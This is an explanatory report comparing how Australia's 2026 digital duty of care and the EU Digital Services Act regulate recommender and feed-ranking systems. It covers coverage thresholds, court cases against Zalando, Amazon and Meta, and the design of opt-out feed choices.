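# Regulating recommender and ranking algorithms: Australia's digital duty of care and the EU Digital Services Act

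## How feeds are ranked and how the EU and Australia came to regulate them

A recommender system is software that selects or orders the posts, videos or products a user sees. Most large social media apps open on a personalised feed, which the recommender system builds using data about the individual user. A simpler alternative is a following feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, usually newest first.

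The European Union and Australia both regulate feed-ranking systems through broader laws. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online intermediaries, with the heaviest on the largest, and the EU has supervised the biggest platforms under it since 2023. Australia's Parliament passed its digital duty of care on 25 November 2026. The duty requires online services to ensure a safe online environment so far as is reasonably practicable, and companies will have about a year to prepare. Both laws also deal with matters such as illegal content and complaints, and much of the text in each is unrelated to feeds.

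### How software ranks a feed

When a user opens an app, the platform may have a fraction of a second to choose from many millions of posts, so its software works in stages. The first stage is a search that needs little computation and narrows the posts to some hundreds or thousands of candidates. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers, which the software picks because people with similar histories responded to them or because they resemble posts the user has lingered on.

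A machine-learning model then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. Trained on records of past behaviour, it estimates separate probabilities that the user will like the post, reply to it, share it, watch it to the end, hide it or report it. The calculation accounts for whether a post is true, or whether the user will later be glad to have seen it, only if the company collects data on those things, for example by surveying users, and includes them.

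The software next combines the predictions into a single number for each post:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The sum has one term for each possible action. The company sets each weight according to how much it values that action, and the weight can be negative for actions such as hiding or reporting a post. Real systems use many more actions than a textbook example, and some combine them in more complicated ways, but a weighted sum is the usual starting point.

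In the last step, the software removes posts that break the platform's rules or that the user has already seen, and it may move others down without removing them. It spreads out posts by the same author, inserts advertisements and sorts the remaining posts by score. The company also logs what the user does next and uses those records to train the model, so each ranking affects the data behind later predictions.

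An invented example shows how much rides on the weights. Take two posts and one user:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

If a reply counts for ten likes, post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and post B scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45, so B ranks higher. If replies and likes count equally, A ranks higher, with 0.11 to B's 0.09. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and only the weight the company gives a reply has changed. B ranks above A once a reply counts for more than about 1.67 likes.

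Suppose B is a provocation that people reply to mainly to argue. A platform that rewards replies will then favour provocations, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. But B might equally be a friend's question about where to eat, and the company might weight replies heavily to favour conversation over passive scrolling, so the weight alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

A safety measure at the filtering stage may not change the order either. If the platform halves B's score because B looks like borderline content, B's score is 0.225, which is still higher than A's. The company could truthfully report that it demotes such posts, even though the user would see the same order as before.

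### Where a law can take hold

A legislature can change what people see by restricting the data that ranking models use. If a platform may not use data about an individual, its model cannot estimate that user's chance of replying to a particular post and must use cruder signals, such as how recent the post is or how many people have replied to it. The DSA partly takes this approach by requiring the largest platforms to offer an option that does not rely on profiling. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as interests or behaviour.

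Ranking weights are the most direct target for regulation and probably the hardest to write rules for. A cap on the weight of replies would be easy to draft, but a company could get round it by adding a closely correlated action, such as opening the replies, and giving that a high weight. Both laws let companies set their own weights but require them to assess and reduce the harm their design may cause. After such an assessment, a platform might lower the weight on replies or try something else.

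Legislatures can also regulate the interface around the ranked posts, such as the endless scroll, the like count and the button that switches the ranking off. The Australian law calls such functions "design features", a term that also covers the recommender system, and calls a control that lets users manage them a "user empowerment tool". Interface rules are easier for outsiders to check than rules on ranking weights, which don't appear on the screen. Anyone with an account can see whether a switch exists and how many taps it takes to find.

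Platforms can also learn more than regulators about how a feed affects people. A company can give one random group of users a reply weight of 10 and another group a weight of 1, then measure how much each group argues, sleeps badly or closes the app. A regulator cannot run this experiment, and without the results it will struggle to judge whether the company's choice was reasonable. This is why platforms have duties to write down risks, submit to audits and open data to researchers. These duties do not change the feed directly, but most of the other rules would be hard to enforce without them.

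### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the DSA in December 2020, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in October 2022. Because it is an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state without national parliaments passing their own versions.

The Digital Services Act took effect in two steps. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines as very large if they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It named the first 19 in April 2023, and the heaviest duties began to apply to them about four months later. The regulation has applied to everyone else since 17 February 2024.

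Supervision is divided the same way. The Commission supervises the very large platforms, and it alone enforces the duties that apply only to them. The main one is the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the DSA treats as risks of society-wide harm that stem from a very large service's design, functioning or use. Smaller platforms answer to a national authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator, in the country where they have their main EU establishment. In Ireland, where many American companies have their European headquarters, the coordinator is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Commission's central role is partly a response to experience with the EU's data-protection law, under which Ireland's data-protection authority led many of the biggest cases and drew many complaints from elsewhere that it was slow.

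### Australia's road to a duty of care

Australia already had a specialist regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, whose origins go back to 2015. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the Commissioner can order services to remove certain kinds of material, such as cyberbullying aimed at a child or intimate images shared without consent. These powers mostly apply to individual items that have already been posted.

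The Basic Online Safety Expectations and the industry codes, both made under the Act, are more forward-looking. The Expectations, which the communications minister first issued in 2022, set out what the government expects of services. Since 2024 they have included an expectation that services consider user safety when designing recommender systems. The Commissioner can require a company to report on how it is meeting the Expectations but cannot penalise it for failing to meet them. The industry codes are enforceable. Industry associations draft them, mainly to deal with illegal material and content unsuitable for children, and the Commissioner registers them or writes a binding standard if a draft is inadequate.

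Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, led the statutory review that found this arrangement inadequate. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), an official summary of the case for reform, the review judged that removal powers, unenforceable Expectations and industry codes had provided real protection but could no longer cope with the scale of online harm. The review also argued that platforms earn money from engagement, and that a duty of care would give them a regulatory reason to put safety first where the market does not. This argument applies directly to ranking weights.

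That summary gives the policy weak support on some points. The government relied on the review instead of a new impact analysis. The Office of Impact Analysis checked only whether the review's options were relevant, because it does not assess the quality of documents that replace its own process. The communications department estimated the cost to Australian businesses at an average of A$1.408 million a year over ten years. That figure is of little use for judging the cost to the large platforms, most of them American, whose ranking systems prompted much of the debate.

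Michelle Rowland, then Australia's communications minister, promised in November 2024 to legislate a duty of care. IJM Australia, a charity that works with survivors of online child sexual exploitation, welcomed the promise in *Digital Duty of Care a Necessary Step for Online Safety Act Reform* (2024). At about the same time, a parliamentary committee also recommended the duty and asked that users be able to alter, reset or turn off their recommender systems. Zoe Daniel, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill, which lapsed. The government then turned to a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which took effect on 10 December 2025.

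The government formally responded to the review on 14 April 2026. It supported a single, overarching duty of care outright, but supported the review's list of harms only in principle. That list ranged from child sexual abuse and bullying to "problematic internet use" and threats to social cohesion.

The Australian Government's issues paper *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), published in May, proposed that every service under the Act maintain effective systems and processes for preventing serious harm. A service would not be liable for each harmful post, though frequent harmful posts could be evidence of a breach. The paper proposed little on feeds. It treated recommender systems mainly as a channel through which illegal or seriously harmful material might spread, and it listed tools for adjusting recommendations among the things a service could choose to provide. The finished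 law goes further, requiring user empowerment tools and annual risk assessments that cover addictive features, according to *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Braue, 2026).

On 8 September, communications minister Anika Wells released an exposure draft, a bill published for comment before it goes to Parliament, with a media release entitled "My feed, my way". People had two weeks to respond. Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care* (2026) had said in July that there was still a long way to go, but the government introduced the bill on 15 October. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* (2026) lists social media, games, apps and AI chatbots among the services it would cover.

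The House of Representatives passed the bill the same month with 23 amendments (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). No party holds a majority in the Senate, and the opposition Coalition had come out against the bill, so the Labor government needed the Greens' votes to pass it there.

The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on the bill on 20 November. Its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), examines whether the core standard was clear enough and how the bill defined harm. The committee's deputy chair, Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, was also her party's chief negotiator. On 24 November, Labor and the Greens struck a deal that added a right for users to sue and raised the maximum fines. The next day the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43, according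 to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

### When the Australian duty starts, and what it replaces

In Australia, a bill passed by both houses becomes an Act when the Governor-General gives royal assent. Assent is a formality, but the timetable depends on it. Press reports after the vote still treated the bill as not yet law. Smalley (2026) calls it "pending" in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, and Taylor (2026) wrote on 2 December in *Digital duty of care laws* that Australians "could soon" have the right to sue.

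Under the exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), new take-down powers, including one against apps that generate fake nude images, would begin the day after assent, and the duty of care would begin 12 months after assent. This is consistent with Stan's report that the law as passed takes effect in a year. If Parliament kept the draft's wording, the duty cannot start before 25 November 2027.

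In May the Australian Government proposed to absorb the Basic Online Safety Expectations first and the industry codes "potentially, over time". The September draft went further and repealed the codes and standards on the day the duty would begin. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm analysis, interprets the draft as replacing the Expectations as well, and Braue and Stan both report that the law as passed displaces the industry codes. The complaint schemes for cyberbullying, image-based abuse and similar harms were to stay.

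Replacing detailed codes with a broad duty carries some risk, because a company that knew exactly what a code required must now work out for itself what is reasonable. The government responded in May that existing codes and standards would serve as a baseline, so that protection would not fall, and that services would have guidance during the transition year. The minister, or the Commissioner at the minister's direction, would also be able to add binding rules by legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament could veto.

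The codes remain binding until the duty begins. The expectation about recommender systems also remains in place. The Commissioner can ask a platform how it is meeting that expectation, but cannot fine a platform for ignoring the expectation.

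## Deciding which services and which ranking systems are covered

A law about ranking must define which companies owe the duties and which software counts as ranking. The EU starts with a limited group of companies and adds duties as a service grows, while Australia starts with nearly every service on the internet and lets a minister exempt some of them.

### The EU's tiers

The DSA's rules on recommender systems apply to online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. These include Instagram, app stores and marketplaces for independent sellers. The rules don't cover email, private messaging, or a streaming service that ranks only its own catalogue, even if that service personalises heavily. A newspaper with a comment section is also excluded if the comments are only a minor addition to its journalism.

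Most of the Digital Services Act's platform duties do not apply to small firms. A company with fewer than 50 staff, and with annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million, is exempt from Article 27, which requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The heavier duties, such as offering a feed without profiling and assessing systemic risks, apply only to services the Commission has designated as very large.

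The Commission must adjust the threshold of 45 million users if the EU's population changes by 5% or more. Platforms publish their average user numbers every six months. The Commission can also use other information. It ends a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

There is a good case for deciding coverage by number of users. If a change to the ranking weights makes one user in a thousand sleep worse, it affects 45,000 people on a platform of 45 million and 100 people on a platform of 100,000, but auditing the smaller platform does not cost proportionally less. Companies can also tell roughly whether they are covered. The Commission has little room to favour particular companies, because it must designate any platform that crosses the threshold.

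But user numbers are a crude measure of risk. In 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a live-cam pornography site, because it had continued to have too few users, though its content was no less risky for a child who found it. A forum where a few thousand people encourage one another to self-harm would never come near the threshold. It would have to deal with reports of illegal content but would not have to assess systemic risk. A platform that dominates a small country would also be exempt from that assessment, since even one used by everyone in Hungary would have fewer than 10 million users.

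Companies count their own active users. A person counts as active after seeing the platform's content once in the month, with or without an account. The company should leave out bots and avoid counting one person twice across devices. Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels, reported 41 million EU users in early 2024 and later said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The Commission started checking its count. In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature, but left private messages out.

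The EU's General Court, which is the first court to hear challenges to Commission decisions, has also found fault with how the Commission adopted its method for counting users. In September 2025 it annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because the Commission had put the method into those decisions, when the DSA required a more formal kind of legal act. The ruling did not affect the companies' designations, but the error is awkward for a system that depends on user numbers.

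### The Zalando and Amazon cases

Two retailers have challenged their designation in the top tier before the General Court. One is Zalando, a German fashion company that sells its own stock and lets partner companies sell on its site. The Commission designated it in April 2023, counting about 83 million users. Zalando argued that only visitors who had seen partners' products should count, and it estimated their number at about 31 million based on the partners' share of sales value.

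The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. It agreed that Zalando does not host other people's information when it sells its own stock, so that side of the business is not an online platform. But Zalando could not show which of the 83 million visitors had seen only its own products, so the judges held that the Commission could count them all. They also rejected the argument that the counting rules were too vague to be lawful. On proportionality, they noted that a marketplace can spread dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population.

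A shop that sells both its own and partners' products would benefit from better records. If it can identify which visitors see partners' products, it has a chance of staying under the threshold. Otherwise, the Commission may use the highest visitor count.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself. It argued that large marketplaces do not create the kind of systemic risks the DSA addresses, and that the duties breach its rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property, equal treatment and freedom of expression. The duties it challenged included Article 38, which requires an option without profiling. In September 2023, the president of the General Court had already refused to suspend that rule while the case was pending.

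On 19 November 2025 the court also dismissed Amazon's case. It accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, because they cost money and constrain how a company organises itself, but found the interference justified. Legislators have wide discretion in such matters, and the court found no manifest error in their view that marketplaces of this size carry systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal goods.

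Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which reviews points of law. Under the General Court's reasoning, a shop cannot leave the top tier by proving that it is less dangerous than a social network. This makes the tier simple to administer but also gives critics their strongest argument against it.

### Australia's near-universal duty

The Australian Government's September exposure draft shows how the scheme works, but not its final wording. Parliament amended the bill heavily, and the section numbers had changed by the time the Senate committee reported in November.

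The draft's list of online services includes social media, messaging, websites and apps in general, web hosts, search engines, app stores and internet providers. It also includes businesses that make, supply or install equipment for using these services, and services that let people generate material with AI and share it. A company is responsible for a service if it provides the service or can control it from day to day. Zalando's argument would fail under the draft, because a shop that sells only its own stock still runs a website.

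The minister can then exempt a service, or a class of services, if satisfied that it poses little risk to users in Australia or that Australians use it very little. An exemption can cover the whole duty or only part of it, such as the risk assessments, and can come with conditions. The minister must first ask for the eSafety Commissioner's advice and consider it, but does not have to follow it.

This approach deals with the Stripchat problem because it covers a small, dangerous forum from the first day, without anyone having to prove how many people visit it. New kinds of service are likely to fit somewhere on the list. The duty also adjusts to each service to some extent, because a provider need only do what is reasonably practicable, given how likely and how serious the harm is and whether the cost of preventing it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

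That flexibility does not extend to the draft's requirement that every provider carry out a written risk assessment at least once a year. Failing to carry one out is itself a breach. The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualify the general duty but do not appear in the assessment requirement. A volunteer who runs a website for a local gardening club would therefore have to write an assessment every year until the minister exempted such sites.

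The larger weakness is how much the rules leave to discretion. "Little risk" and "used minimally" have no numerical thresholds, so a company near the limit cannot work out for itself whether it qualifies. The minister can exempt a single named service, which invites lobbying that a fixed threshold would not. The minister can also declare that a service is social media, which brings in stricter rules for children.

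Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that overly broad definitions would complicate compliance. They asked for rules narrowly targeted at demonstrable harms. The Senate committee also considered which services the duty would cover and how burdensome risk assessments would be.

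Australia's draft duty also covers a narrower range of risks than the DSA. In a critique of the draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted that a "safe online environment" means protection from harmful content and conduct. It doubted that the duty would in practice extend to risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the DSA. However, the Australian duty applies to almost every service, whereas the EU asks only a few dozen services about its wider range of risks.

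### What counts as a recommender system

Article 3(s) of the DSA defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise specific information in its interface. The definition expressly includes search results and any other way of "determining the relative order or prominence" of what appears. It does not mention personal data, so a system that sorts a list by date is also covered.

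Personal data matters only at the next step, the option without profiling. The DSA uses the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under that definition, a system profiles a person only if it uses personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting their interests.

Australia's draft combines both steps in one definition. A service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material "by reference to any information that the service has associated with" a user's account and display that material to the user. The definition does not require evaluation or prediction.

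The draft names five design features: the recommender feature, the endless feed, the feedback feature (such as a count of how many people viewed or liked a user's post), the time-limited feature (posts that vanish after a while) and the logged-in feature, which covers services that require an account to access one or more of the previous three. The draft treats all five as having "negative behavioural impacts" without requiring proof, and the minister can add more. Autoplay and push notifications are not on the list. The DSA has no equivalent list.

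Five common kinds of ranking show how far the definitions diverge:

| | EU: recommender system? | EU: profiling? | Australian draft, read literally: recommender feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised video feed | Yes | Yes | Yes when logged in, doubtful when logged out |
| Following feed, newest first | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| List of what is popular nationally | Yes | Probably not | Only if the country comes from the account |
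| Search results | Yes | Only if the software evaluates the user | Only if account information affects them |
| A shop's product ranking | Yes, if it hosts other sellers | Only if the software evaluates the shopper | Only if account information affects it |

The Australian definition may not cover personalised feeds shown to people who have not logged in, because they have no account for the information to be associated with. Many video sites personalise these feeds using a cookie or another identifier on the device. EU law treats this as profiling, because such identifiers can be personal data. The possible gap matters because Australia bars under-16s from holding social media accounts, so they can only view these services logged out.

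To show the national list, the software has to know which country the user is in. According to guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, simply classifying people by known characteristics, such as age or sex, is not necessarily profiling; it depends on the purpose. Showing everyone in Portugal the same list therefore seems not to be profiling. In Australia, the list would be a recommender feature if the service chose it using the country in the user's account settings, but probably not if it used the user's internet connection.

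The definitions produce similar oddities in search and shopping. Search results that depend only on the words a user types do not involve profiling. They might still fall within the Australian draft definition if the service saves each search to the user's account, because the search terms are then account information. A shop that hides products it cannot deliver to the customer's saved address is also using account information to select material, though few people would call that an algorithmic feed. The Australian definition refers to selecting material but not to ordering it. A shop that showed every customer the same 40 products, in an order predicted for each customer, could therefore argue that it had selected nothing. That argument is not available under the DSA, which refers to order and prominence.

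### The following feed

The most important mismatch concerns the following feed, which the software builds by selecting posts from accounts the user follows. The follow list is information associated with the user's account, so on a literal reading the feed is a recommender feature. In EU law it is a recommender system but probably not profiling, because the software carries out the user's instruction and does not try to work out what the user is like.

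Read literally, the Australian draft would move users who opt out of personally recommended content from one recommender feature to another. This is hard to reconcile with the policy. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), the media release that accompanied the draft, promised users a way to opt out of such content, and the German broadcaster DW reported that those who did so would see only accounts they had chosen to follow.

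The consequences for adults would be limited, because the draft does not forbid recommender features. It requires providers to manage them appropriately and to supply whatever user empowerment tools the minister specifies, and the minister could define those tools so that the following feed counts as the alternative. Children are a harder case, because the draft would stop these features from operating for under-16s on social media. Excluding the following feed from the definition of a recommender feature would not be enough to allow it for them, because a following feed that loads more posts as the user scrolls is also an endless feed. The draft defines that term broadly enough to include a page with a "load more" button.

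This question matters for the law as passed only if Parliament kept the draft's definition. Smalley reports that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds under the final law, which suggests that legislators had some non-algorithmic feed in mind but does not show which feeds would qualify. If Parliament did keep the wording, an Australian court would not have to adopt the most literal reading. The Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires courts to prefer the interpretation that best achieves a law's purpose, and allows them to consult the explanatory memorandum when a provision is ambiguous or its ordinary meaning leads to an absurd result.

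New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024, which restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, is drafted more clearly. It covers selection based on information associated with the user or the user's device, so it includes logged-out viewers. It excludes posts from accounts the user has expressly asked to see, which exempts feeds of followed accounts.

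## Giving users a choice over ranking

The EU and Australia both want users to be able to switch off personalised ranking. The EU has required the largest platforms to offer this since 2023, and a Dutch court has ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to make the option easier to find and keep. Australia's Parliament has given the communications minister the power to require a choice of default feed, but the minister still has to write the rules.

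### What the DSA requires

Article 27 of the DSA applies to every online platform above the small-firm exemption. A platform that uses a recommender system must explain the system's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have for changing them. The explanation must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A company that counted one reply as ten likes would therefore have to tell users that replies weigh heavily, and why, but probably would not have to disclose the exact ratio.

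Article 27 does not require a platform to offer any ranking options. A platform with a single ranking can comply by describing it and stating that users cannot change it. If a platform offers several options, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens.

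Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. A very large platform with a personalised feed therefore has at least two options, so the rule on where to put the control always applies to it. If such a platform uses separate systems to rank its home page and its short videos, it must offer an option without profiling for each.

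The DSA lets companies make the personalised feed the default for every user. It also doesn't specify what the non-personalised alternative must contain. When the duty to offer one began in August 2023, Meta let European users limit Reels and Stories to people they followed, newest first. TikTok let them replace its personalised For You feed with videos popular locally and around the world.

Article 25 limits how platforms can present this choice, because it bans interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission may issue guidelines on particular practices, such as making one option more prominent than others or using pop-ups to ask users again after they have chosen. The article does not apply to practices covered by the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. This exception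 could make Article 25 harder to apply to feed settings, which nearly always involve personal data.

The Commission has started to enforce the rules on options. Its investigation of the shopping platform Temu, opened in October 2024, covers both the explanation of the main parameters and the option of ranking without profiling. A national court was the first to hear the question of whether a user's choice has to last.

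### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta in the Amsterdam District Court in September 2025. The main defendant was Meta's Irish subsidiary, but the group also named Facebook Netherlands and the American parent, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*. Bits of Freedom used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent matters, because the Netherlands was about to elect a new parliament, as DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) explains.

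Both apps use a profile of the user to help choose recommended posts, which they put into the user's timeline by default. Huting notes in *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta* that users once saw only chronological updates from the people and organisations they followed.

Meta offered a feed without profiling, so the dispute was about how easily users could reach it and whether it stayed on. The option was behind the app's logo on Instagram and in a different menu on Facebook, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Bits of Freedom also complained that the apps returned to the profiled feed at the start of every session and whenever a user moved between sections.

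On 2 October 2025 the court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. It also held that Meta's automatic algorithmic feeds were a "dark pattern" prohibited by Article 25 (Jahangir, 2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*). A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make.

Neither Article 27(3) nor Article 38 states that a choice must last. A company could therefore argue that it complies as long as users can pick the unprofiled feed at any time, even if they have to pick it again every day. In a passage that Bits of Freedom (2025) quotes, the judge reasoned that a choice that does not last defeats the DSA's purpose of putting users in control.

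Article 27(3) seems better read as requiring platforms to keep a user's choice. The phrase "preferred option" suggests a setting that the platform remembers, and a right to choose does little for users if the company can undo the choice an hour later. But the EU's legislators could have written a persistence requirement and did not, which a company could argue on appeal. Even if a higher court decided that Article 27(3) permits resets, it could still uphold the finding under Article 25 that undoing a user's choice impairs free decisions. The company would probably reply that Article 25 does not apply, because a reset turns profiling back on and the GDPR already covers profiling.

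The court ordered Meta to make the option without profiling directly and easily accessible for the home page, reels and comments, and to keep the user's selection when they moved around the app or reopened it (DLA Piper, *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice*, 2025). Meta had two weeks to comply, and would otherwise owe €100,000 a day up to €5 million, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Meta To Offer Simple, Persistent Opt-Out From Profiled Feeds*. The maximum penalty was less than half an hour of Meta's worldwide revenue.

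Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the Commission and EU regulators, not national courts, should settle such questions. It also told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that it could not make the changes in two weeks. EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025) reported on 13 November that the court gave it more time. The election that made the case urgent had taken place on 29 October.

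The ruling is limited as a precedent. Summary rulings are provisional, so an appeal or a full trial can replace them. The order protects only users in the Netherlands, and courts in other member states do not have to follow it. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point for the whole EU.

### My Feed, My Way

Under the Australian government's "My Feed, My Way" plan, which the Prime Minister described in September, social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. Users could opt in to personalised recommendations or opt out and see posts from the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters it would be "genuine and enduring", according to Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026).

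Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts, so the new part is the choice of default. Someone can open that tab every day and still see recommendations first the next time they open the app. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) makes this point and suggests testing an app by choosing the following feed on a Friday and checking which feed opens on Saturday.

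None of this was in the exposure draft that the government released the same day. The draft left it to the minister to specify user empowerment tools in a legislative instrument, which did not yet exist. This mattered most for adults because, as UTS pointed out, the draft's duty to protect users from harmful design features covered only children.

Leaving such details out of an Act has advantages, because app interfaces change every few months and a minister can amend an instrument much faster than Parliament can amend a law. The drawback is that members of Parliament had to vote on the feed choice without seeing those details.

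The bill changed several times on its way through Parliament. Communications minister Anika Wells had reduced her own powers under the bill before she introduced it in October, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister's powers* (2026). House amendments then required user empowerment tools to be prominent and easy to use. The DSA similarly requires the control to be "directly and easily accessible", but it also requires it to be in the section where the ranking happens. The Australian wording could be broader in another respect, because "easy to use" could cover whether users understand a control's label as well as whether they can reach the control.

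The Senate committee's report examined what the tools would mean for providers and how much power the minister should have over them. Labor then gave up the minister's power to classify new online harms and exempted small businesses and religious organisations, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). The deal with the Greens also added penalties for platforms that fail to protect users from harm caused by addictive algorithms, but its reported terms do not mention the default feed.

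The law as passed still lets the minister specify which services must offer the choice and how their controls work, according to GeekRadar, and the communications department is consulting on those rules during the 12-month transition. The Act sets a general standard that the tools be prominent and easy to use. The rules have to set the details, including the wording and timing of the notification, what happens to people who ignore it, the order of posts in the following feed and how long a choice lasts.

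Either house can veto the rules, and Labor has no majority in the Senate. The Coalition and the Greens could reject the rules there with the votes of a few other senators, but they could not rewrite them. If the Greens dislike the default the minister chooses, they may have to decide whether weak rules are better than none.

### Opt-out, opt-in or a forced choice

A platform can give everyone the personalised feed by default and let them switch it off (opt-out), or give everyone a non-personalised feed until they ask for personalisation (opt-in). It can also require users to choose before they see any feed (forced choice).

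The difference between opt-out and opt-in matters because many people never change a setting. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 40 want the personalised feed enough to go and find it, 15 want the following feed just as much, and 45 will stay wherever the company puts them. Under opt-out, those 45 stay on the personalised feed and bring its total to 85, compared with 40 under opt-in. Under a forced choice, the 45 have to answer, and the result may depend on the wording of the question and which button is bigger.

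The DSA lets platforms personalise feeds by default if users can opt out. This default helps new users, who follow nobody yet and would otherwise see an empty screen, and creators without an audience, who rely on recommendations to reach strangers. But the company that profits from personalisation also designs the opt-out and loses money when people use it, so it has an incentive to make the option hard to find. Meta's placement of the option in a menu behind its logo is consistent with that incentive.

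The Greens and Teach Us Consent, an Australian campaign group, favoured opt-in with explicit consent, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. The group's campaign, Fix Our Feeds, wants social media to return to chronological posts from followed accounts unless a user asks for something else. Opt-in protects people who never look at their settings, who may include some of those the feed harms most. It also gives platforms an incentive to make the switch easy to find, because they need users' permission. But platforms may also ask constantly, as websites do with cookie banners, until people agree just to stop the requests. Opt-in also treats silence as refusal, which is no more accurate than treating it as consent.

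The government avoided both labels. It said platforms would have to provide tools that offer both options, and users can expect pop-up messages, according to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out*. Making users choose assumes nothing about what they want, which probably made the policy easier to defend politically. But it works only if users cannot dismiss the question. If they can close the pop-up, the feed they see next is the default, and if that feed uses recommendations, the system is in effect opt-out.

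Who writes the question also matters. Since 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Apple sets the wording of the two buttons. Most estimates suggest that a majority of users refused. That share might have been quite different if each app had written its own buttons. The Australian rules could also set the wording, and could require buttons of equal size.

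Researchers have run trials of non-personalised feeds to find out whether people are better off without personalised ranking. The case for giving users a real choice does not depend entirely on the results, since someone might reasonably want control over a feed that does them no measurable harm.

### What fills the feed instead

The EU and Australia define the alternative feed in different ways. Article 38 restricts the data the ranking uses, while the Australian plan, as the government has described it, restricts whose posts appear. A feed can therefore pass one test and fail the other:

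| Alternative feed | Article 38 of the DSA | My Feed, My Way as described |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Probably passes | Passes |
| Followed accounts, ordered by the user's predicted reactions | Fails | Unclear |
| Most popular posts in the country | Probably passes | Fails |
| Posts on topics the user picks from a list | Probably passes if the platform infers nothing more | Fails |

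The second row is the most important for the Australian rules. Opting out determines which accounts supply the posts, but the service still decides their order, as GeekRadar notes. Opting out also does not by itself tell users what information the app collects. In the invented example of reply weights, if both posts come from friends and the platform still counts a reply as ten likes, the provocative post still ranks first after the user opts out.

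Platforms have a fair argument for some ranking beyond newest-first, which favours whoever posts most often. An account that posts 20 times a day may bury a close friend's weekly post, and someone who follows 800 accounts will miss most of those accounts' posts. But a platform can deal with much of this without predicting anything about the user, for example by limiting how many posts from one account appear in a row or letting people mark a few accounts as favourites.

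New users need another option, because a following feed is empty until they follow someone. Fix Our Feeds would allow a separate discovery feed that shows broadly popular content without using the person's past behaviour. TikTok's European option works similarly. Such a feed avoids profiling, though it may still favour provocative posts if the platform measures popularity by counting replies.

### How long the choice lasts and how far away the control is

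Undoing a reset takes little effort each time, but the effort adds up. A person who opens an app 12 times a day and needs two taps to get back to the following feed makes 24 taps a day, or 8,760 a year, while someone who prefers the personalised feed makes none. Few people will keep switching back for long, and the company can then truthfully report that hardly anyone uses the option.

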